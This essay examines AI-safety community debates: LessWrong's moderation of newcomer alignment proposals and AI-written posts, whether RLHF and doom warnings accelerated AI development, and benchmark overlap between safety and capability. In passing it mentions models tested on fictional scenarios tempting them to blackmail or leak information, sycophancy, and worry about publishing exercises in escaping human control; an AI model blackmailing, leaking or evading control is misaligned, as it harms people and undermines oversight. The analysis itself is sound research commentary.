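### Teaching people to attack their own ideas

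The field can lose more when newcomers waste years on ideas that others have already tried than when moderators spend minutes on their posts. Wentworth thought teaching could shorten that time. In MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, he had his participants propose plans and find flaws in one another's. He also encouraged them to change projects, and most did so several times.

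For two days they also practised predicting what Wentworth would say about a plan, and on a third day they did the same for Yudkowsky. Wentworth's "very tentative" impression was that the whole programme had saved the median participant about three years. If that is right, it saved a dozen people roughly 36 years in total in one summer. But Wentworth was judging his own course and had no comparison group.

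One newcomer wrote that a similar exercise at a conference had led them to drop their bad ideas and start learning the key problems. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, suspected that too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer", an imagined Yudkowsky, and ended up thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms, and that this had harmed alignment research on average. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the exercise to keep his opinions separate from the participants' own. When he disagreed with participants, they sometimes said that their imaginary version of him had already made the same objection.

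Yitz, a commenter, pointed out that a bad first idea is no reason to deny someone funding, because people presumably learn faster when they can work full time. Wentworth largely agreed, but he wanted to pay for training designed to help newcomers mature, instead of funding their first project and hoping they would mature by accident. Another commenter said that funders already gave almost any promising person a few months of support to study, though they usually refused to fund the common ideas.

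Conjecture tried to produce more varied ideas with Refine, a three-month paid fellowship for people who wanted to develop their own research directions. The first cohort finished in 2022, and Conjecture planned no others for the foreseeable future, according to *What I Learned Running Refine*.

It takes less effort to write down what doesn't work. *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* argued that many people repeat ideas that others have already rejected, that many more keep new ideas to themselves because they assume somebody has already rejected them, and that a good list would help both groups. One commenter replied that an explanation of why an idea fails is more useful than a list of failures. Another thought that people who don't understand the basic problem need to learn more before they share guesses. A third suggested spending at least five minutes looking for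 reasons your own proposal might not work, which doesn't require a list.

Threads for questions and rough ideas give newcomers somewhere to post. In spring 2023, LessWrong's moderators began blocking first posts that covered only introductory material and sending their writers to open question threads. A thread for rough ideas, *Share AI Safety Ideas Both Crazy and Not*, followed in March 2025. A few people get useful criticism in these threads, but there is no good evidence on whether participants go on to do better work.

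### How strict should the filter be?

LessWrong's other remedies limit what newcomers can post. In April 2023 Raemon suggested a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week. The site would relax this limit for users whose contributions were upvoted. Raemon also compared a first post to an "admissions-essay" that should make its point clear in about three sentences. Posts about AI would face a higher standard than most, simply because there were so many.

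According to a draft explanation for rejected users, the site's core readings run to more than half a million words, which would take over 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In the discussion of *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one user asked moderators to distinguish people who challenge the site's basic assumptions, which is valuable, from people who repeat an old objection such as "we can just unplug it". A tired moderator with a minute per post could easily confuse the two.

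The site's team lead described moderation as a trade-off between accepting bad posts and rejecting good ones. At a given level of skill, a moderator can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. The lead thought the right balance depended on volume, because the site can absorb a few bad posts but not a large number.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 posts arrive, of which 5 are good, and a lenient filter accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. On average, about 5 good posts and 10 bad ones get through. With ten times as many submissions in the same proportion, the filter lets in 45 good posts and 95 bad ones. A stricter filter that accepts 60% of the good and 2% of the bad would let in 30 good posts and 19 bad ones, but it would reject 20 good posts instead of 5. So a surge of weak proposals can make it harder for a good newcomer to get a hearing,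 even if it takes little of anyone's time.

LessWrong publishes a log of rejected posts partly so that users can catch these mistakes, but that only works if people read it. Rate limits are milder than bans, though the team lead worried that some amounted to 80% of a ban without seeming that severe to the moderators.

The rules on AI-written text are stricter. LessWrong's 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any, and told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A 2,000-word post would need at least 40 minutes of checking and editing, which restores some of the effort that chatbots had removed. In March 2026 LessWrong replaced these rules with a requirement to put any text that an AI has written or substantially edited in a marked block. Software rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector, even if the writer is an established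 user.

The moderators' main reason was that readers treat a post as testimony, so a writer should be able to explain, when asked, why they are so confident about a claim. This matters for alignment proposals because a reader who finds a flaw in one needs an author who understands it well enough to respond.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules treated careful use of AI the same as careless use. He often dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it and edits the result. He thought he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that none would have set off the detector. They also said that people, including many established users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stood behind AI-written text.

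The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum had a similar experience when it asked writers to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had barely used it wrote needless disclosures, while others opened low-effort AI posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to labelling posts automatically with a detector (EA Forum, 2026). Detection also has drawbacks for honest writers. In *midtermist12's Quick takes*, midtermist12 complained that suspicion of AI help puts off people with real expertise and only an hour to spare. This user had a full-time job and would not have posted without AI help.

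A related complaint is that LessWrong's rules stigmatise useful automated research. One user argued in early 2026 that anyone who got an AI to do good alignment work would then have to persuade people to read it despite its AI label. The user thought doing the work should be enough, and asked why anyone would spend months guiding an AI through a project if the result would be grouped with careless posts.

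A moderator replied that the rules allow people to use AI for research and restrict only how they present AI-written prose. The moderator also thought that AI systems could not yet do alignment research cheaply enough to make up for the bad posts a looser rule would let in, and that when they could, the results would most likely come from the big laboratories first. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement about their abilities is dated. The argument about volume has held up better, because the same improvements help people produce bad proposals that take longer to recognise.

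## Can a weak alignment idea speed up AI capabilities?

An idea for making AI safe might make it more powerful. Of the harms in premise 4, this is much more serious than the loss of moderators' time. Researchers call this side effect of safety work a capabilities externality. The term also covers work that only makes AI systems easier to sell.

An alignment idea speeds up capabilities most directly when a method that makes a model more honest, say, also makes it better at other things. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post from 2026, gives the example of "let's think step by step". Adding these words to a question gets a language model to reason at length before it answers. According to the post, the trick helped with many kinds of task and led to new training methods. It wasn't an alignment proposal, but anyone with access to a model could have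 tried it.

A safety method can also speed up the industry without making any model cleverer. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that insults its customers. Once safety researchers have stopped the insults, the company can sell the chatbot and spend the revenue on building a stronger one.

A weak alignment method may also speed up capabilities by giving developers false confidence. It prevents the failures they have already seen, so they build a more powerful system, in which the method no longer works.

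A completely useless idea can't improve a model or a product, so it can speed up AI only by giving false confidence. To speed up AI by improving a model, an idea has to be partly good and reach a developer who wasn't about to think of it anyway.

### The dispute over human feedback

Most of the argument about these side effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing a quiz sheet. Engineers then give it good answers to imitate, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

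1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI's alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, which the company later used to train ChatGPT. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Critics said alignment research had set off a commercial race. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

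He argued that RLHF mattered little to the industry's profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that safety researchers contribute only a small part of progress in AI, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. Regardless, he thought it unwise to hold back methods that make AI do what people want. He compared it to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters oppose new ones.

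Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of this was due to RLHF. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive things, and that RLHF was the best way to stop that. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better underlying model than the public had seen before.

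The evidence they argued over was poor. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But other commenters pointed out that the supervised model had learned from answers people had rated highly, so it had also benefited from human feedback. Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved wildly and had apparently not been trained with RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since other models without RLHF didn't share its faults.

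Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was going more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks.

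Christiano estimated that his part in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by perhaps a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, though he called this a wild guess. Over three years, a 0.3% speedup is about three days.

These estimates assume that each piece of work speeds up a large industry slightly. Counting a few weeks' acceleration leaves out another of Habryka's worries, that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which would make regulation harder.

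### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's claim that other people would have developed RLHF is probably the weakest part of his defence. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, disputes it and makes the fullest recent case that alignment research advanced capabilities. According to the essay, alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped to build large language models and then added RLHF. Geoffrey Irving led a team working on RLHF at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that RLHF would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

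So the people who would otherwise have done the work were often other alignment researchers, who also excused it by saying that someone else would do it. The essay also traces much of ChatGPT to WebGPT, a model that could look things up on the internet. Some researchers joined that project because they thought a model that could check facts would be more honest. A colleague described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

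The essay is less convincing about how much RLHF added to imitation. It cites OpenAI's finding that testers preferred answers from InstructGPT, a small model trained with RLHF, to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The essay assumes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison used GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. That comparison therefore can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitating good examples.

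Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang". People would underestimate what AI could do, invest too little, and then catch up in a sudden and more dangerous rush. *What just happened?* replies that researchers can use this argument to justify speeding up almost anything, as long as they assume something else will limit progress later. If they each use it to justify removing a different bottleneck, nothing will be left to slow progress.

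Christiano did not think all this was harmless. He thought the best argument against his group was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all. He also disagreed with a commenter who thought that work has no net effect if others would have done it anyway, because he thought doing it sooner matters.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that developing a method can have quite different effects from launching a product that uses it. Before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had built a similar chatbot, Claude, but chose not to release it. RLHF made both chatbots possible, but the rush started because OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT.

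Still, safety work sometimes decides whether a company can release a product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) discusses OpenAI's explanation for withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as "launch-blocking". If a company keeps that promise, a researcher who fixes the flattery also removes an obstacle to the launch.

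Many people would call it a success if an alignment idea also sped up capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses "alignment tax" to mean what a company gives up by making its system safer. If a safety technique also improves the product, the tax is negative and even a greedy company will adopt it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are simple and reduce capability very little. Companies will therefore tend to adopt the safety ideas that help them compete, whatever their inventors intended.

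### Chalk for a doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can raise the danger even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall from a height where she would only break a few bones.

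Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that an AI system will certainly suffer a serious failure, defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. The third is that safety measures postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse. These premises imply that people should not provide AI safety measures. The three present this conclusion as a puzzle about which premise to give up.

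The first premise carries much of the weight. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure without a safety measure and *D* the damage it would do, and let *q* and *E* be the same quantities with the measure in place. Then the measure reduces expected damage if

*qE* < *pD*.

Suppose failure is certain without the measure, but the measure doubles the damage a failure would do. The measure is still worth having if it cuts the chance of failure to 40%, because expected damage falls by a fifth. If it cuts the chance only to 60%, expected damage rises by a fifth.

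Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to keep up with AI capabilities, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. They compare near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do damage without such precision. Even if AI helps with safety, and its power to protect usually exceeds its power to harm, one lapse could be disastrous.

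They also discuss the reply that a fall can teach the climber something. This may be the best reply in the case of AI, since developers would learn what to fix from a series of small failures. But someone who wants those lessons might also want them early, while the failures are still small.

This argument counts against good safety work more than against newcomers' bad ideas, because the chalk in the story does improve the climber's grip, and a hopeless scheme on a forum gives AI developers no such help. A useless scheme could still be dangerous if people trusted it, and thezvi feared that newcomers might wrongly believe they had solved alignment. But a company would have to share that belief and act on it, and there seems to be no record of a company relying on an amateur's scheme.

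Christiano doubted the false-confidence argument even for RLHF. Critics said RLHF hides faults that developers would otherwise have to fix properly. He answered that without it, developers would use cruder patches, so withholding it wouldn't force them to find a deeper solution.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety overlaps with capabilities. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety tests.

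They used a correlation between rankings, which is 100% if two tests rank the models in the same order and −100% if they rank them in reverse order. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. In each row of this table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capabilities |
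|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

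Around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capabilities. A company could improve its scores on these by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Abstract arguments did not reliably predict which tests had this fault. Even two measures of the same property, how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

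This doesn't show how much safety research speeds up AI, because more capable models may score better on a safety test even if the work of improving that score adds nothing to capabilities. But researchers who want a higher score on such a test may be tempted to get it by making the model more capable, and Ren and colleagues thought that much work on supervising very capable AI had taken that approach.

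More recent measurements suggest that the overlap between safety and capability scores depends heavily on how researchers score the safety test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Scores that averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

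On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with usable results. Small samples were also misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models (0.02).

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives one reason a more capable model can score worse on safety. GPT-5 might rate as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

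*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* examines whether safety research needs the most powerful models. The researcher collected 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and had an AI model rate them. Of the 477 it could rate, only 2.7% needed a leading model for their main result. Another 32.9% benefited from stronger models but could have established the main result without them, and the rest used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a leading model.

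These ratings depend on an AI's judgement, and they cover what safety research draws from capabilities research, not what it contributes to it. Premise 4 depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of safety research, which nobody seems to have measured. The best available figures for this are still guesses like Christiano's and Habryka's.

### Do newcomers' ideas get that far?

RLHF, WebGPT and Sparrow all came from expert teams with large models, programmers and paid testers. There appears to be no documented case of an amateur's alignment proposal making AI systems more capable.

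Such a case might be hard to trace, because a company engineer who picked up a trick from a forum post would have little reason to credit it. But an idea faces considerable obstacles before it can speed up capabilities. Someone has to read the post, turn a vague suggestion into code, test it, and persuade colleagues to use it in a model that is very expensive to train. These obstacles also prevent a newcomer's good idea from making AI safer.

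It may be easier to get a capability gain from a weak alignment idea than a safety gain. A company can find out within days whether a trick improves a model's test scores, but it's much harder to find out whether the trick would restrain a system more powerful than any that exists. So if a proposal contains both a useful trick and a doubtful theory of safety, companies are more likely to keep the trick.

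Suppose, for illustration, that newcomers post 1,000 proposals a year, and one in 10,000 speeds up AI by three days, the amount Christiano's guess implies for his own work. The expected speedup would be about seven hours a year. If one proposal in 100 had that effect, the total would be a month a year, which would be alarming. No such case is known, which makes the lower rate more plausible but doesn't rule out a rare idea with a much larger effect.

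AI research agents are making untested ideas easier to act on. A newcomer who can't program can now ask an agent to write the code and run an experiment on a small, freely available model. Most published safety research doesn't need a leading model, so this could produce real findings, along with doubtful experiments like those LessWrong's moderators were seeing by early 2026.

But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, or the reverse. Christiano hoped other methods would follow RLHF and expected some of them to start working on a small version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Companies have the same agents and far more computing power, so they will probably find most simple improvements themselves. Agents therefore make it more likely that a newcomer's idea works, but also more likely that a company already has it.

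Whether an alignment idea speeds up capabilities also depends on the kind of idea. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* wants to make AI better at philosophy so that it can help with alignment. The commenter thought a new training method would usually spread to other uses, but a collection of recorded philosophical discussions would not, because training on one kind of task seldom improves a model much at distant ones. The post's author was less sure, since reasoning well about messy questions may also help an AI design better AI.

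The same commenter was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies aren't trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the systems that control it. An outsider adds little to general abilities, because companies are already working on them as hard as they can, but might add a good deal to these other skills by publishing a large set of exercises in escaping human control.

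### Keeping ideas secret

Some groups have tried to avoid these side effects by not publishing. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It was looking for basic insights into how intelligent systems work, which might help people build AGI as well as align it.

MIRI's policy of keeping research private prevented outsiders from correcting the work or building on it. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that its main private research programme had largely failed, and it later turned to warning the public and policymakers. Because most of the work is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

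Conjecture's policy on information hazards, published in July 2022, sorted projects into secret, private and public, and allowed only named individuals to know about secret ones. Conjecture said newcomers lacked feedback, and they will find it even harder to get if experts keep their best ideas secret. There seems to be no public assessment of whether the policy stopped any leaks.

Keeping an idea secret may also do little to delay its spread. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that AI would keep improving if companies simply used more computing power. He never released it, but other writers published similar arguments. Staff can also act on what they know after changing employers. When Irving moved to DeepMind, he couldn't tell his new colleagues that OpenAI had built models more than ten times the size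 of its published one, but he could urge them to hurry.

Christiano thought it was unrealistic to hope that RLHF would go unused simply because nobody had thought of it. He was probably right, since several companies had strong reasons to look for such a method. Secrecy makes more sense for an idea that few people are looking for, such as a way around a particular safeguard.

Individual researchers face the same choice. The scientist Michael Nielsen considered taking his book about neural networks offline as his worries about AI grew. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) called this short-sighted, because he would have been reacting before thinking the problem through.

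*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious users, since a technique that gives people finer control over an AI also gives criminals that control. An expert could write such an assessment fairly easily, but a newcomer often can't tell whether an idea is dangerous, already known or wrong without showing it to someone.

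## Has warning about doom itself sped up AI development?

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody is also saying that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it. The five premises leave out this harm, which could happen even if no newcomer ever proposed an alignment idea.

In spring 2023, the researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that the ideas around AGI doom have "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with the ideas around the race to build AGI. People who believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that somebody is bound to build it, may conclude that someone careful should build it first. Their progress then makes doom easier to imagine. Kulveit thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread worry about doom than all the earlier outreach. He was giving interviews about AI risk to the Czech media at the time,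 so he wasn't recommending silence.

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a LessWrong post from that April, developed his remark into an argument. Toxoplasma is a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and the rodents they eat. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander had compared this cycle to the way opposing causes spread by enraging each other.

The post lists seven pieces of evidence, beginning with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Two others are that engineers who hear about doom might find the technology irresistible or the race inevitable, and that investors might see a huge opportunity. The remaining four are mostly about how AI progress helps doom talk, or how the two keep each other in the news. For example, Yudkowsky had written about doom for many years but got his *TIME* article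 and a TED talk only after AI had advanced a great deal.

That last point is true, but it isn't evidence that doom talk speeds up AI. The points about engineers and investors describe a plausible mechanism but give no example of it. The writer was unsure whether there was enough evidence to make the comparison with Toxoplasma useful. So the argument depends mostly on history, particularly how three companies began.

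### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Altman wrote on Twitter in early 2023 that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) reports that Altman also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

Altman is a reliable source on his own decision, but a less reliable one on whether Yudkowsky's influence was greater than everyone else's. That claim would put Yudkowsky ahead of the people who worked out how to train large neural networks. Yudkowsky was also a prominent critic of what Altman's company was doing, so Altman had an obvious reason to tease him. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the remark as "twisting the knife".

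According to the same review, Greg Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped start. But a young person fascinated by AI is likely to come across Yudkowsky's work, so we can't tell from these links whether the two men would have done something else without it.

### A conversation about chess

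Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Transformer credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis and Legg to their first major backer, the investor Peter Thiel, who also donated to Yudkowsky's institute.

Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, according to Business Insider's summary of a *New York Times* report. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's home he brought up how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

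This gave Thiel a large share of the company. Pulse estimated that his fund would have received around $164 million, more than a quarter of the $600 million Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded a lot of AI safety work, said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%.

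Yudkowsky probably helped DeepMind get money early, but he did it through an introduction to Thiel, which is different from frightening someone into building AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that fear of doom moved Thiel to invest. Hassabis was very determined and might have reached Thiel some other way or found another investor, although probably few people wanted to fund an AGI company in 2010.

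### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's response to it made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran.

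Both men knew the arguments about doom. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* the summer before, and a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says both had read the book and both met Bostrom in 2015.

In the emails, however, the founders worried most about who would control AGI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a later message, which Tech Emails reproduces from the trial exhibits, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Transformer also interprets the emails as showing fear that Google would develop AGI first.

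This is only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence, so beating Google wouldn't help. The founders agreed that AGI would be immensely powerful but cared more about who would own it. A warning that nobody can control AGI gives people a reason to stop building it, but those who hear it can still compete to keep AGI out of the wrong hands.

Musk and Altman described similar motives at the trial in spring 2026. Musk testified that AI "could kill us all". He also said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Altman testified that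 the founders thought no single person should control AGI (OPB, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

The emails deserve more weight than the testimony. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so each side had a reason to stress its good intentions. Musk's story about the insult also leaves out Altman, who proposed the project to him. The judge told lawyers that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. She later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

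The emails also show how a worry about safety can become a plan to go faster. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to do to be "in the business of building safe AGI": have the best AI results each year, increase its GPUs (the chips that train AI models) from 600 to 5,000, grow from 55 staff to 200 by 2020, and secure an overwhelming hardware advantage. These steps would all make AI more powerful, but weren't specifically about safety. Nine days later, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

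There is less evidence about Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* repeats a *New York Times* summary that the people most afraid of AI decided to build it themselves. Nothing like the OpenAI emails seems to have come out about Anthropic. Its founders were already building large language models, and without Anthropic they would probably have carried on at OpenAI or elsewhere. So fear of AI may have added a competitor without adding many researchers.

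### Would someone else have built it?

Google and Facebook needed little encouragement to spend heavily on AI. When Brockman had a draft of OpenAI's announcement ready in November 2015, Musk wanted it to name a much bigger sum than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what those two companies were spending. The following February, Brockman reported that one researcher was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook and another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some stock.

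The gap in computing power was even larger. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever estimates that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs in July 2017, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Sutskever believed that people with enough hardware would eventually find the right algorithms. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots, in June 2017.

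Still, OpenAI made a difference. On the day of its launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. By July 2017, according to Sutskever, DeepMind was using one of OpenAI's algorithms. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while Google and Anthropic were holding back similar chatbots.

Concern about AI probably made it cheaper for OpenAI to hire, since people may accept lower pay for work they think will protect humanity. Altman wrote that the new recruits felt ready for DeepMind's offers, which didn't have "do the right thing" on their side.

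It is less clear how much OpenAI depended on Musk. OpenAI (2024) puts his donations at less than $45 million and those of other donors at more than $90 million, so he gave less than a third of the total. A smaller OpenAI might have survived without him. But he also promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors didn't provide, and he offered to call undecided recruits. Both may have brought in people and money that the donation figures don't capture.

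To estimate how much the warnings sped up AI, let *p* be the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without them, and *t* the time by which OpenAI has brought AGI forward. The expected speedup is

*p* × *t*.

If *p* is one half and *t* is Christiano's guess of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT, the warnings account for half a week to two weeks of the speedup. Habryka's guess of 8 to 16 weeks gives four to eight weeks. But both guesses cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI had also shown that language models keep improving as they get bigger, which may have mattered more. If all of OpenAI's work sped up AI development by two years, the warnings would account for one year at the same *p*.

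This formula leaves out DeepMind, whose history is connected to the other companies'. Musk feared Google partly because it owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had never found its first investor, the later companies might not have appeared in the same form. But Google had its own laboratory, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole chain to one introduction in 2010.

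Doom talk therefore probably sped up AI development in the past, mainly by helping to persuade a few people to start OpenAI. Several months seems a reasonable guess for the size of the speedup. A few days would be surprising given how much OpenAI did, as would several years given what Google already had. Most of this influence came from a book and from writing that reached a small circle before 2016, well before doom talk reached the general public.

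### Einstein's letter

Some commenters on the Toxoplasma post accepted that warnings might speed up AI but didn't think this counted against the people who gave them. One wrote that nobody should blame Einstein's publication of special relativity in 1905 for Hiroshima. The commenter wouldn't blame even Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt without considering what would have happened if he hadn't sent it. Without a centralised military project, Enrico Fermi might have published his work on graphite reactors, where German scientists could have read it.

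The letter Einstein signed in 1939 is the better comparison. It warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped to start the American effort to build one. Altman's 2015 email follows a similar logic, with Google in place of Germany, and mentions the Manhattan Project. Sending the letter may have been reasonable even if it brought the bomb forward, so whether a warning speeds up development is a separate question from whether the person who gave it deserves blame.

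Another commenter asked what people were supposed to do if talking about a dangerous technology makes others build it faster. The commenter argued that silence would only delay the builders slightly, and that without a warning they would certainly cause a disaster. A third commenter thought market forces would eventually produce AGI anyway, so the only choice was whether someone warned people first.

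This reply assumes that builders who have heard the warnings are safer than builders who haven't, and the record on that is mixed. In November 2015 Altman planned to write into OpenAI's bylaws that its board must consent to the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Two months later, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away freely could be very dangerous. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, though he thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. People who had never heard of the danger would have had little reason to discuss any of this.

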